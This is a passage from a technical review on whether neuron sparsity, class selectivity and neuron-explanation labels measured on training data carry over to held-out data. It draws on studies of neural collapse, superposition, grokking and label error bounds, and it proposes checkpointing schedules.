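Hui and colleagues point out that this partly depends on when training stops. They would expect the training ratio to reach 0 for every size of training set if training continued forever. The fall in the test ratio depends less on when training stops, but it isn't surprising, because a network that classifies new images more accurately can't scatter them as widely. The experiment is still good evidence that a value measured on a small training set is a poor predictor of the value on new data.

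The gap may be smaller in earlier layers. In one preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They measured this only on the training images, so the result suggests where to look for a gap but doesn't establish its size.

### Why class averages can miss this difference

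The class selectivity index ignores the variance within a class, so it can be identical on the training and held-out data while the collapse ratio differs greatly. Suppose a unit outputs exactly 0.60 for every training image of its preferred digit and exactly 0.20 for every other training image. On held-out data, it outputs 0.12 more for half the images of each digit and 0.12 less for the other half. The class averages are unchanged, so the index is 0.50 on both sets. The collapse ratio, calculated for this one unit, is 0 on the training data and 1 on the held-out data.

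AUROC would also miss the change. It stays at 1.0 because the unit's weakest response to a preferred digit (0.48) is still above its strongest response to any other (0.32). d′ would detect the change, falling from infinity to 3.3, because it divides by the spread of the responses. The fraction of silent responses might detect it too. With a cut-off of 0.10, that fraction rises from zero on the training data to 45 per cent on the held-out data, where the unit outputs 0.08 for half the images of other digits.

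In a ReLU layer, extra variance can also change the averages. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 0.60 for every training image of its preferred digit and −0.20 for every other training image. The ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, so the index is 1. If half the held-out sums are 0.40 higher and half are 0.40 lower, the preferred digit still averages 0.60, but the other digits now give 0.20 half the time and zero otherwise. Their average rises to 0.10 and the index falls to 0.71.

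The unit also becomes less sparse, as its share of silent responses falls from 0.90 to 0.45. So the stronger collapse on training data probably causes some loss of selectivity on new data in layers with many zeros. Hui and colleagues' ratios can't be used to estimate that loss, because each ratio combines all the units in a layer.

A small difference in collapse also doesn't guarantee that selectivity holds. If all the held-out images of a digit activate a unit 0.10 less than the training images do, the selectivity index falls, but the variance within the digit stays the same because Hui and colleagues measure it around the test average.

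### Memorised examples in a toy model

Neural collapse concerns whole classes, but Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied how a very small network stores individual examples in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features. Each feature had a 99.9 per cent chance of being zero, so a typical input had about ten nonzero features. They rescaled every input to the same vector length, then trained the network to compress it into two hidden units and reconstruct all 10,000 numbers from them.

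Two units can't give each feature its own unit, but they can give features different directions in the plane formed by the units' two activations. Storing more features than there are units in this way is called superposition. Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of this plane each training example has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the pair of activations for example $i$ and $\hat h_i$ is the same pair scaled to length 1. They calculated a similar value for each feature, using the pair of weights that connects it to the hidden units.

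With a small training set, the examples lie at the corners of a regular polygon. Five examples form a pentagon, and each has a value of 2/5. The features, plotted in the same plane, form no clear pattern. With a large training set, five of the features form a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. With a medium-sized training set, neither the examples nor the features form a regular pattern, and the error on new data rises before it falls again.

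The network with five training examples has learned almost nothing that applies to new inputs. Each feature is so rare that about 95 per cent of new inputs share no non-zero feature with any of the five. Henighan and colleagues suggest that a network overfits when it stores individual examples instead of general features, though they call this a naive theory and leave open whether it applies to real networks.

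Measures computed on one unit at a time could miss this sort of memorisation. If the first of five examples lies along the first unit's axis, that unit outputs 1 for it and 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the others (in units of the pentagon's radius). No unit responds to only one example, although each example has its own direction. The toy model has no classes, and its hidden units can output negative numbers, so it doesn't predict a gap in the class selectivity index or in sparsity.

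Other researchers have reproduced the main result. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but the tidy arrangement of features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He also found that the model shifts to representing features once each has appeared roughly ten times in the training data, or about 10,000 examples for features this rare.

In another experiment, Jermyn repeated a single example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example where it would otherwise have stored a fifth. A network can therefore generalise in most respects and still memorise a few examples, which would barely affect a gap averaged over the whole training set.

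### Evidence that sparsity holds on new data

The best evidence against a large gap in sparsity comes from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each transformer layer contains a small network with one layer of hidden units. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted how many of these units have a non-zero activation for a given input. They used ReLU versions of T5, a language model, and ViT, an image classifier.

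About half the units were active before training, as expected with random weights. By the end of training, an average of 2.7 per cent were active in T5, ranging from 1.1 per cent in the sparsest layer to 12.0 per cent in the densest. The abstract gives averages of 3.0 per cent for T5 and 6.3 per cent for ViT. Li and colleagues computed most of these values on training data, but they also measured a trained T5 on evaluation data and found that the layer-by-layer curves for the two sets of data "align very closely".

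This direct comparison of population sparsity on training and held-out data in a large network showed no visible gap, but the plot uses a logarithmic scale. On an axis running from 1 to 100 per cent, the difference between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent takes up only about 2 per cent of the height, so a relative change of a tenth would be easy to overlook. The comparison is also limited to layer averages and to T5.

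Individual units could still behave differently. Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of a T5 model on 409,600 tokens (words or parts of words) and found no dead units, but the least active unit responded to only about 0.001 per cent of the tokens, or around four. That is far too few to compare the unit's responses on two data sets.

Further experiments show that a layer can become sparse without learning anything that generalises. Li and colleagues replaced 50, 70 or 100 per cent of ViT's training labels with random ones. Activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70 per cent. With entirely random labels, the early layers became even sparser and the later ones denser, but every layer had fewer than 10 per cent of its units active. Replacing the images with random pixels also left fewer than 10 per cent of units active.

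In the third experiment, Li and colleagues generated new random images with random labels throughout training. The first four layers were sparser than in normal training, while some middle layers had about 10 to 20 per cent of their units active. The network never saw the same example twice, so memorisation can't explain this sparsity. They suggest that the training process itself is responsible, and prove for a simplified case that the first updates reduce positive activations on average.

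If sparsity arises this easily, similar sparsity on training and evaluation data is weak evidence that the units have learned general features. A layer could have 3 per cent of its units active on both sets but activate the wrong units for a new image.

The denser middle layers in the third experiment also suggest there may be a gap. In the random-pixel experiment, where images were repeated, every layer had fewer than 10 per cent of its units active. Repetition may therefore make these layers sparser on the images they have seen, but Li and colleagues don't report how sparse that network was on new random images.

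Theunissen's thesis provides some evidence about individual classes. For a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, it shows the percentage of each digit's MNIST training images that activate each unit, and reports the same tendencies on a test set. These percentages are closer to a measure of selectivity than a layer average is. But the tendencies could be similar even if the percentages differed slightly, and a unit that responds to 90 per cent of 3s in both sets may respond with very different strengths in each.

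### Training in a single pass

The networks in Hui and colleagues' main experiments saw each image many times. Developers often train large language models on their text only once, or stop before the end. Hui and colleagues note that a network trained this way doesn't collapse on its training data, because training stops before the network fits every example, but that it can perform as well as one trained to fit them all.

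When a text appears only once in training, the network's activations for it just before the update on that text are effectively held-out measurements. After that update, the text has influenced only one of perhaps hundreds of thousands of updates, so any change in activations specific to that text is likely to be small. If T5 saw each text at most once, we should expect the close match that Li and colleagues found.

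Even when developers use a training set only once, a famous speech or a standard software licence may appear in it thousands of times. For models trained this way, how often a passage or a near copy appears in the training data is more informative than whether it appears at all. An investigator could group texts by this count and compare sparsity between the groups.

Sparsity is also harder to measure in these models. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, explain that most of them no longer use ReLU, so many hidden-unit values are near zero but few are exactly zero. Their method keeps the largest activations that together make up a chosen share of the total size and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a chosen cut-off. With activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a share of 80 per cent, two of the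 four remain, so the sparsity is 0.50.

Szatkowski and colleagues then increase the sparsity until the model's accuracy falls to 99 per cent of its original value, and call this level the model's critical sparsity. In Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, critical sparsity varied substantially between tasks and tended to be higher for tasks the model was better at. A critical sparsity measured on one collection of questions may therefore not apply to another, even if the model was trained on neither. They also warn that methods that do choose cut-offs may overfit the data used to set them.

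### Distribution shift

A distribution shift can change sparsity or selectivity even if a network hasn't memorised anything. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, argue that language models respond more sparsely to harder or less familiar inputs. They measured sparsity in the vector that a model's last layer produces for the final token of a prompt. This vector combines the outputs of all the layers, so its entries aren't hidden units in the way that T5's ReLU units are.

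Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the sum of squares that comes from the largest k per cent of entries. In one model, Top-k Energy, Hoyer sparsity and a third measure each had an absolute correlation above 0.89 with difficulty across the five levels of a set of mathematics problems. Hoyer sparsity also rose by about 0.04 when a prompt contradicted what the model had learned. The effect was noisy for individual prompts and clear only in averages.

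Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain all of this. A hard mathematics problem may be no less familiar than an easy one, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that only the developers can check these models' training data. Prompt length could also account for part of the effect in some of their experiments. They made multiple-choice questions harder by adding up to ten wrong answers, which also made the prompts longer, and in another experiment longer prompts had sparser final states.

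In a more controlled experiment, Jin and colleagues trained transformers on artificial facts linked by logical rules. They tested how well each network remembered facts, combined rules in familiar ways, and combined them in ways outside the training distribution. The following values are for the largest 5 per cent of entries.

| Network and training steps | Memorised facts | Familiar combinations | Unfamiliar combinations |
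|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion parameters, 1,500 | 30.28% | 30.54% | 30.84% |
| 1.34 billion parameters, 2,000 | 30.00% | 30.23% | 30.55% |
| 1.34 billion parameters, 2,500 | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |
| 0.17 billion parameters, 2,500 | 27.64% | 27.58% | 27.76% |

In the largest network, sparsity increased consistently but only slightly from memorised facts to familiar combinations to unfamiliar ones. At 2,500 steps, accuracy fell from 81 per cent on memorised facts to 63 per cent on familiar combinations and 38 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while the sparsity measure rose by only 0.15 and then 0.36 percentage points. In the smaller network, activations were slightly less sparse for familiar combinations than for memorised facts. These figures have no error ranges, and checkpoints from one training run aren't independent repeats.

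The activations aren't very sparse in absolute terms either. In a long list of normally distributed random numbers, the largest 5 per cent would account for about 28 per cent of the sum of squares, which is close to every value in the table. The three tests also require different amounts of reasoning, so even the small increase from memorised facts to familiar combinations can't be attributed solely to the difference between seen and unseen data.

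A third data set can separate the effect of fitting from the effect of a shift in the data. The investigator evaluates the same checkpoint on the training data, held-out data from the same source, and data from a new source. Suppose a layer's average selectivity is 0.52, 0.50 and 0.41 on these sets, respectively. Fitting then accounts for a change of −0.02, and the new source for −0.09. Comparing only the training data with the new source would give a gap of −0.11, which could wrongly suggest severe overfitting.

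The same comparison is useful when researchers change the data deliberately, as Zhang and Wu did when they showed pictures with more varied object sizes to their number-trained network.

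## How the gap changes during training

Park's undergraduate thesis at the University of Bristol provides the most direct evidence on how the gap develops. It tracks sparsity and selectivity on both training and test data over 30 epochs. This comparison was a side check in a study of which training conditions make a network sparse and selective when the training objective rewards neither.

### Park's experiment

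Park trained a small network on MNIST's 60,000 training images and tested it on the other 10,000. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel), a single hidden layer of 256 sigmoid units and ten outputs. Park used four optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate, or step size, to every weight, while Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam adjust the step for each weight according to its past updates. For each optimiser, Park tried five learning rates, kept the best, and trained the network three times. These are the average results on the test images at the end of training:

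| Optimiser | Learning rate | Test accuracy | Hoyer sparsity | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1 | 97.7% | 0.238 | 0.328 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 98.1% | 0.315 | 0.392 |
| Adadelta | 1.0 | 98.2% | 0.331 | 0.410 |
| Adagrad | 0.1 | 98.1% | 0.608 | 0.654 |

Park plotted both measures on training and test data over the epochs, then plotted the training and test values against each other with the identity line. The values differ most in the early epochs and end up very similar. The few points away from the line all come from the beginning of training. Park concludes that the measures differ little between training and test data.

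That conclusion is reasonable for the end of training, but Park calls the difference "slight" without giving its size, and doesn't say in the text which values were higher. The comparison uses layer averages, so it can't show whether individual units kept the same values or the same preferred digits. It also covers only this baseline network, although Park later trained deeper and wider ones.

### An early gap is the opposite of what overfitting predicts

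Before the first update, a network's weights are random and don't depend on the training images. Any gap between sparsity or selectivity measured on training images and on test images can then only come from sampling error or a difference between the two sets of images.

For a network like Park's, sampling error before training should be tiny. If an untrained sigmoid unit has no preferred digit and its activations vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the formula for the upward bias of small samples gives a class selectivity index of about 0.001 on 6,000 training images per digit and 0.002 on 1,000 test images per digit. The layer's Hoyer sparsity would be close to 0 on both sets. For example, it is 0.005 for an image on which the 256 units' activations have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

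Overfitting should then widen the gap during training, since a network has to be trained on images, usually many times, before it can respond to their peculiarities. But Park's gap is largest at the start of training and then closes.

Averaging over changing weights would produce this pattern. If Park recorded the training activations while the network was still learning, the false gap in each epoch would be about half the change in the measure during that epoch, as calculated earlier, and the gaps would add up to about half the total change over training. With SGD, sparsity probably rose from about 0.005 to 0.238, so the false gaps would total about 0.117 over 30 epochs. If half of the rise took place in the first epoch, the false gap would be 0.058 in that epoch and average 0.002 in the other 29. On a plot, the first point would be an outlier and the rest would appear to lie on the identity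 line.

In the first epoch, this explanation would account for almost all of the gap. Activations recorded then come from images the network has not yet been trained on, as in single-pass training, so memorisation can't have affected them.

However, the published pseudocode shows only the test measurement, so Park may not have recorded the training values this way. If Park made a separate pass with fixed weights, the early gap needs another explanation.

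The direction of the gap can help show whether moving weights or overfitting causes it. Moving weights would put the test values above the training values with SGD, Adadelta and Adam, but below them with Adagrad, the only optimiser with falling values. Overfitting would lower test selectivity with all four. If the points in Park's plots lie on one side of the identity line for Adagrad and on the other side for the other three optimisers, moving weights are the likely cause.

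This check should exclude the first epoch with Adagrad. The values were already high at the first measurement, after 1,200 updates, although an untrained layer of sigmoid units normally has a sparsity near 0. They must have risen sharply during that epoch and may have begun to fall within it, so the sign of the false gap is hard to predict.

Batch size is a cleaner control because changing it can reverse the trend without changing the optimiser. When Park trained with SGD on one image at a time, sparsity and selectivity started high and gradually fell instead of rising. If moving weights cause the gap, it should therefore have the opposite sign after the first epoch with a batch size of 1 rather than 50.

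A new measurement would settle the question more directly:

1. Retrain the baseline network and save its weights before training and after each of the first five epochs.
2. With the weights fixed, measure 1,000 training images per digit and a matching number of test images at each checkpoint.
3. Also record the running averages of the training activations during each epoch.

If the early gap appears with the running averages but not with fixed weights, the recording method caused it. A gap that exists before training must come from the images, for example because the test digits are written in a slightly different style. If the gap is absent before training but present with fixed weights after the first epoch, the network responds differently to its training images at that stage, which would be surprising.

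### Why a late gap would be hard to see on MNIST

Park's networks classified about 98 per cent of new images correctly, so the close match at the end of training doesn't show that sparsity and selectivity generalise well when a network overfits. Under the error-dilution model described earlier, misclassified images alone would lower average selectivity by only 0.006 or 0.007 with any of the four optimisers. On an axis from 0 to 0.7, that is roughly the size of a plotted dot.

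A larger gap could still arise if correctly classified test images activated the units differently from training images. The most likely difference is that activations vary less within a class on the training data, as found in neural collapse, but class averages may not reveal this at all. Park's result is therefore good evidence that a layer's average sparsity and selectivity are similar on both data sets when a network generalises well, and very little evidence about networks that make many errors on new images.

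Park's error bars don't change this. They show the standard error over three training runs, all measured on the same 10,000 test images, so they leave out the uncertainty from using this particular test set.

### Selectivity can peak in the first epoch

Other studies don't compare training and held-out values, but they show when the measures change fastest, which is when holding the weights fixed matters most. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They calculated each channel's class selectivity index at every epoch on the 50,000 validation images.

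Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's main blocks of layers. It fell quickly over the next three to five epochs in the first three blocks and then settled slowly, but it stayed high in the last block.

These values come from images that weren't used for training, so memorisation of training images can't explain the early peak. The peak also seems to matter for learning. Ranadive and colleagues added a strong penalty on selectivity in the first three blocks. Applying it from the start reduced accuracy on both training and validation images, but when it began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as without it. In a separate test, switching off the most selective channels in the first and third blocks did more damage early in training than later, though the pattern was less clear in the second block.

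They suggest that a network is close to linear at first, so its later layers can rely on crude class-selective features in the earlier ones. As support, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more alike in the first few epochs than afterwards. This explanation of the peak is plausible, but the similarity doesn't establish it.

The height of the peak is less certain than its timing. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. By the earlier small-sample formula, a channel with no class preference would have an index of about 0.10 if the standard deviation of its activations were half their mean, and 0.19 if the two were equal. Selectivity could therefore appear to rise just because activations became more variable. The effect of the penalty suggests that the early selectivity is at least partly real, but a curve corrected for this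 bias might have a different shape.

Adding a training curve to this experiment would require equal numbers of training and validation images per class. With all of the roughly 1,300 training images per class, the channel that scores 0.19 on validation images would score 0.04, creating a false gap. Weight changes during measurement would add a second false gap, which would change sign as selectivity rose in the first epoch and then fell in the first three blocks.

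Park's falling Adagrad curve may be the second half of a similar rise and fall. Park first measured at the end of the first epoch, after most of the rise would have happened. The two studies used very different networks and data, though, and Park's other three baselines showed no such decline.

### Activation density falls, then rises

The trend in sparsity can also reverse. In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) measured activation density, the share of activations that aren't zero, in AlexNet and five other convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They wanted to compress activations to move them between processors faster during training.

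In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, density stayed within two percentage points of 50 per cent. In the other layers, it dropped rapidly at the start of training, then gradually rose. The drop coincided with a steep fall in the training loss. Rhu and colleagues suggest that the network first learns which features to ignore, then starts using some of the ones it had ignored. They also think that cuts in the learning rate contributed to the later rise. The five other networks behaved similarly.

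They measured AlexNet's density on the same 50 images every 2,000 updates but don't state whether these were training or validation images. Using the same images throughout ensures that the choice of images can't cause differences between checkpoints. But 50 images can't represent 1,000 classes. If they came from the training set, the network had seen each one about 45 times by the end, so the late rise might be partly specific to those images. Measuring density on 50 validation images at the same checkpoints would have tested this.

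The timing of this U-shaped curve doesn't fit the early peak in selectivity well. Selectivity in ResNet-50 peaked within the first few of 90 epochs, while many of AlexNet's activation maps stayed very sparse for about the first 40 per cent of training. A layer with fewer active units often has more selective ones, but sparsity and selectivity don't have to move together. In one of Park's experiments, Adadelta increased a layer's sparsity while its selectivity fell.

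### Is rising sparsity a sign of overfitting?

Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that rising sparsity can reveal overfitting even without reliable held-out data. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and measured sparsity at each image position across a layer's $D$ filters. They first convert the filters' outputs $a_1,\dots,a_D$ into shares that add up to 1, then measure how evenly the shares are spread:

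$$p_l=\frac{e^{a_l}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}},\qquad H=-\sum_{l=1}^{D}p_l\ln p_l,\qquad s=1-\frac{e^{H}}{D}.$$

The score $s$ is 0 if all filters give the same output and close to 1 if a single filter dominates a large layer. It uses the outputs before the activation function, so a filter's output can count toward the score even if a ReLU would then set it to zero.

In a simple network without regularisation, the test loss began to rise after epoch 4, and sparsity rose at almost the same time. In the second convolutional layer, the jump in sparsity came slightly earlier. Dropout delayed both rises. With batch normalisation, the loss showed no clear rise and sparsity levelled off. Three larger networks showed broadly the same relationship.

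Huesmann and colleagues also built a faulty test set in which half of the 10,000 images came from the training data. The loss on this set was no longer useful for detecting overfitting, but sparsity rose as before. If the relationship were dependable, their measure could be useful when training images have leaked into the test set.

However, the score depends on the scale of the activations as well as their pattern. For four filters with outputs of (2, 0, 0, 0), the score is 0.37. Doubling the outputs to (4, 0, 0, 0) raises it to 0.68 but leaves Hoyer sparsity unchanged. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can often reduce the training loss further by making its outputs larger. This also makes its wrong answers on test images more confident, which raises the test loss. Growing activations could therefore raise both the score and the test loss without any filter becoming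 more specialised.

The levelling off under batch normalisation, which limits the scale of activations, fits this explanation. The result under L1 regularisation fits it less well, because L1 penalises large weights, yet the network trained with it had one of the steepest rises in sparsity. Calculating Hoyer sparsity on the same networks after the ReLU would show how much of the rise comes from scale.

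To test whether sparsity causes overfitting, Huesmann and colleagues added a penalty that kept their score low. The best test accuracy rose from 38.5 per cent in the simple network to 51.2 per cent, and the test loss didn't climb over 300 epochs. But the penalty may have helped by limiting the size of the activations. The network with batch normalisation reached 49.5 per cent in 30 epochs, and its loss had not clearly begun to rise, so with longer training it might have matched the penalised network's accuracy.

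Rising sparsity is unreliable as a general warning sign. It also rose in Park's networks while test accuracy improved, and in AlexNet early in training, when the training loss was falling fastest. A rise is more suspicious once the network already fits most of its training data, but sparsity alone is not enough to identify that point.

A rise in sparsity also doesn't show that there is a train–test gap. If sparsity rose equally on training and test images, the gap would be zero throughout, even in a badly overfitted network. Huesmann and colleagues don't state which of the two their curves come from.

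### Grokking: a gap that could really close

On some small tasks, a network fits its training data almost perfectly but performs poorly on test data, then generalises well after much more training. This delayed generalisation, called grokking, is the best reason to think that a large gap in selectivity could close late in training without any measurement error.

Leon's 2026 paper tests whether mechanisms borrowed from biology can help multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) move from memorising to generalising. It uses two tasks known to show grokking. In the first, each input is 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first three. The other 37 are random, but a network can use them to memorise its training examples. In the second, the inputs have 40,000 dimensions and fall into four noisy clusters, two for each class. About 5 per cent of the training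 labels are deliberately wrong, while all the test labels are correct.

Suppose a unit in the first task has a class selectivity index of 0.50 on the training data. When test accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than guessing, the error-dilution model gives an index of 0 on held-out data. At 75 per cent accuracy it gives 0.25, and at 99 per cent it gives 0.49. The gap would start near zero in the untrained network, widen to −0.50 as the network memorised its examples, and shrink to −0.01 once it generalised. In the second task, a gap might remain, because a network can generalise well and still memorise the wrong labels.

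Park's early gap doesn't follow this pattern. Park reports that test accuracy was nearly always around 90 per cent or higher, so there was no long period when the network had fitted the training images but failed on new ones.

How sparsity changes during grokking is harder to predict. According to Leon's review of the literature, Merrill and colleagues (2023) found that a large, dense group of units fitted the training data first, and a much smaller group took over when the network began to generalise. This could raise sparsity on both training and test data. If the change happens quickly, averaging sparsity while the weights are changing would create a false gap between training and test data at the same time as an investigator is checking whether a real gap closes.

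Leon also describes work by Han and colleagues (2025), who found that neural collapse can appear while a network is still memorising. Activations on the training data may therefore group tightly by class long before test accuracy improves. This means that collapse in a layer is not evidence that its units' preferences will hold on new data.

Leon's measurements can't confirm any of these patterns of change, because they come from trained networks and not from a series of checkpoints. Some of the sparsity scores use training data alone, and others use training and test data combined. The earlier calculation from these scores suggested that, in one task, units were silent more often on test examples, but it describes only the end of training.

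Homeostasis, one of Leon's mechanisms, could create a gap. It raises a unit's threshold if the unit is active on more than the target of 12 per cent of examples in a training batch, and lowers it if the unit is active on fewer. This pushes the silent fraction on the training data towards 0.88, but nothing adjusts the thresholds to the test data. If memorised examples activate a unit more strongly than new ones, the unit can meet the target on the training data but be active on less than 12 per cent of the test examples. Anyone tracking such a network during training should therefore save its thresholds along with its weights.

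### When to save checkpoints

Evenly spaced checkpoints waste effort, because selectivity and sparsity can change more in the first epoch than in the next twenty. The following schedule suits a network like Park's, which receives 1,200 updates per epoch.

| Stage | When to save the weights | What the gap can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Before the first update | Sampling error, or a difference between the image sets |
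| First epoch | After 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,200 updates | Whether a gap appears before the network has seen any image twice |
| Early epochs | After epochs 2, 3 and 5 | Whether an early gap closes |
| Later epochs | After epochs 10, 20 and 30 | Slow widening as the network fits its training images |
| Turning points | Before and one epoch after each cut in the learning rate; at the lowest validation loss; when training accuracy first reaches 100 per cent | Whether the gap changes with these events |

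Saving the weights takes little disk space. Park's network has 203,530 weights and biases, which take up about 0.8 megabytes at four bytes each, so the first twelve checkpoints fit in 10 megabytes. For a very large network, the investigator could save fewer checkpoints but should keep the untrained one and at least two from the first epoch.

Runs that may show grokking need to continue long after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. Tripling the interval between checkpoints each time, for example to 3,600, 10,800 and 32,400 updates, covers a long delay with few files, but the change may fall between two of them. A practical solution is to save the weights every epoch, keep the most recent ones in a temporary store, and preserve them all once validation accuracy starts to climb.

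Every checkpoint should use the same training and held-out images, with equal numbers per class. The noise floor has to be measured again at each checkpoint, because sampling error changes as activations become more or less variable. A gap of −0.02 could be well outside the noise in an untrained layer but well within it after the layer has become sparse.

Each unit keeps its index throughout a training run, so an investigator can track individual units' gaps and preferred classes across epochs, as well as the layer's average gap.

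## Checking neuron labels, probes and learned dictionaries on new data

The class selectivity index and Hoyer sparsity are fixed formulas applied to stored activations. Much recent work adds a second fitting step. Researchers search a list of concepts for the one that best matches a unit, train a classifier (a probe) to pick out units that predict some behaviour, or train another network to represent a layer's activations as a new set of features. Each of these methods can overfit the activations used for fitting, even if the original network was not trained on the examples that produced them.

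The risk of overfitting is greatest when there are far more units than examples. Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small language model, has 348,160 hidden units in its feed-forward layers. If someone randomly marked 2,000 of its answers as true or false, a linear classifier with one weight per unit could almost certainly fit every mark. Researchers could discover that the classifier had learned nothing only by testing it on answers left out of the fit.

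Once a researcher has used a test set to choose a unit's label, it is no longer held-out data for that label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends using separate data to generate an explanation and to score it. Using separate data also lets researchers distinguish overfitting in the choice of label from the network's overfitting to its training images. Suppose a unit's label scores 0.40 on the training images used to choose it, 0.34 on other training images and 0.31 on held-out images. Apart from sampling error, the first drop, of 0.06, comes from searching for the label, and the second, of 0.03, comes from the network's fit to its training images.

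### How far a label's score can be wrong

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how much a label's measured score can differ from its true score. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it looks for a human concept that matches a unit rather than a network that matches human labels. The probing dataset plays the role of the training data.

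The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples on which the unit is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. For one concept chosen in advance and $n$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured accuracy is wrong by at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $|C|$ candidate concepts, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most $|C|$ times as large. Setting this total equal to $\delta$, the accepted risk of error, gives

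$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 examples, 1,000 concepts and 95 per cent confidence, $\ln(2\times1000/0.05)$ is 10.6, and the square root of 10.6 / 20,000 is 0.023. With 95 per cent confidence, then, all 1,000 measured accuracies, including the winning concept's, are within 0.023 of their true values. The winning concept's true accuracy is therefore at most 0.046 below that of the best concept on the list, because its measured accuracy may be up to 0.023 too high and the best concept's up to 0.023 too low.

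The theorem works for any score with a known error bound for a single concept. Two other common scores are AUROC and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of examples where the unit and the concept are both active divided by the number where at least one is. These are the bounds for 1,000 concepts at 95 per cent confidence:

| Score | What limits its precision | Example | Maximum error |
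|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All examples | 10,000 examples | 0.023 |
| AUROC | Balance between examples with and without the concept | 10,000 examples, half with the concept | 0.046 |
| AUROC | The same | 10,000 examples, 0.1 per cent with the concept | 0.73 |
| IoU | Examples where the unit or the concept is active | 100 such examples | 0.23 |

Even a large probing dataset may therefore provide very little evidence about how well a unit detects a rare concept. An AUROC that could be wrong by 0.73 cannot distinguish a unit unrelated to the concept, which would score 0.5, from a perfect one, which would score 1.

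These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller. For example, a measured accuracy of 0.96 on 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.002. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores relations between concepts, which could be used to tighten it.

Searching a longer list of concepts raises the bound for accuracy only slightly, from 0.023 with 1,000 concepts to 0.026 with 20,000. Splitting the data is still better. If a researcher chooses the label on 5,000 examples and scores it on the other 5,000, the correction for searching disappears and the bound falls to 0.019, though this leaves half as much data for choosing the label.

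### Accuracy is precise but a poor guide

Yan and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. They drew 1,000 samples for each setting and recorded the 95th percentile of the error. Accuracy was the most precise score both for a concept present in 5 per cent of examples and for one present in 0.1 per cent. AUROC was second for the more common concept but much less precise than IoU for the rarer one.

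In another simulation, they chose the concept that scored best out of 1,000 and measured how far its true score fell below the highest true score. The shortfall was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, as the theorem predicts. These simulations support the mathematics, but they used examples that met the theorem's assumptions, so they can't show whether real probing data meet them.

Accuracy hardly distinguishes a good label from an empty one when the concept is rare, so these results are not enough to recommend it. In the rare-concept simulation, the unit is active on 5 per cent of examples and the concept is present in 0.1 per cent. As a label for the unit, the concept has an accuracy of 0.951, but a label that never applies would score 0.950. The IoU is only 0.018, because the concept accounts for little of the unit's activity.

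*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 scores by randomly deleting half of a correct concept's labels, which should lower the score, and separately by adding extra labels. Only IoU, the F1-score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. AUROC and accuracy each failed at least one, so IoU is a better choice than either for checking whether a label holds on new data, if the investigator collects enough examples where the unit or the concept is active.

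### What the bound leaves out

The theorem assumes that the unit was fixed before the examples were drawn. This assumption is false when researchers probe a network with its own training data, because those examples helped determine what the unit does.

The bound can fail badly for networks trained on shuffled labels. Suppose such a network is trained on 10,000 images with ten equally common labels, and one of its units is active on exactly the training images labeled "3". On new images, the unit is active a tenth of the time, whatever the label. Its accuracy for "3" is then 1.00 on the training images and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 on new ones. The formula for ten concepts gives an error bound of 0.017, about a tenth of the actual gap of 0.18.

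Probing with held-out images solves this problem if the researcher has already set the activity cut-off, which counts as part of the unit in the theorem.

The bound doesn't cover a distribution shift either, so a label tested on studio photographs may not fit pictures taken on a phone.

### Sets of possible labels

A label can have a reasonably accurate score and still be an arbitrary choice among close rivals. Yan and colleagues show this with a ResNet-50 unit that received the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" when they varied the probing dataset between 100 and 50,000 images. To measure how stable labels are, they use a bootstrap:

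1. Draw 100 samples from the probing dataset with replacement, each as large as the original.
2. Run the labelling method on every sample.
3. Count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

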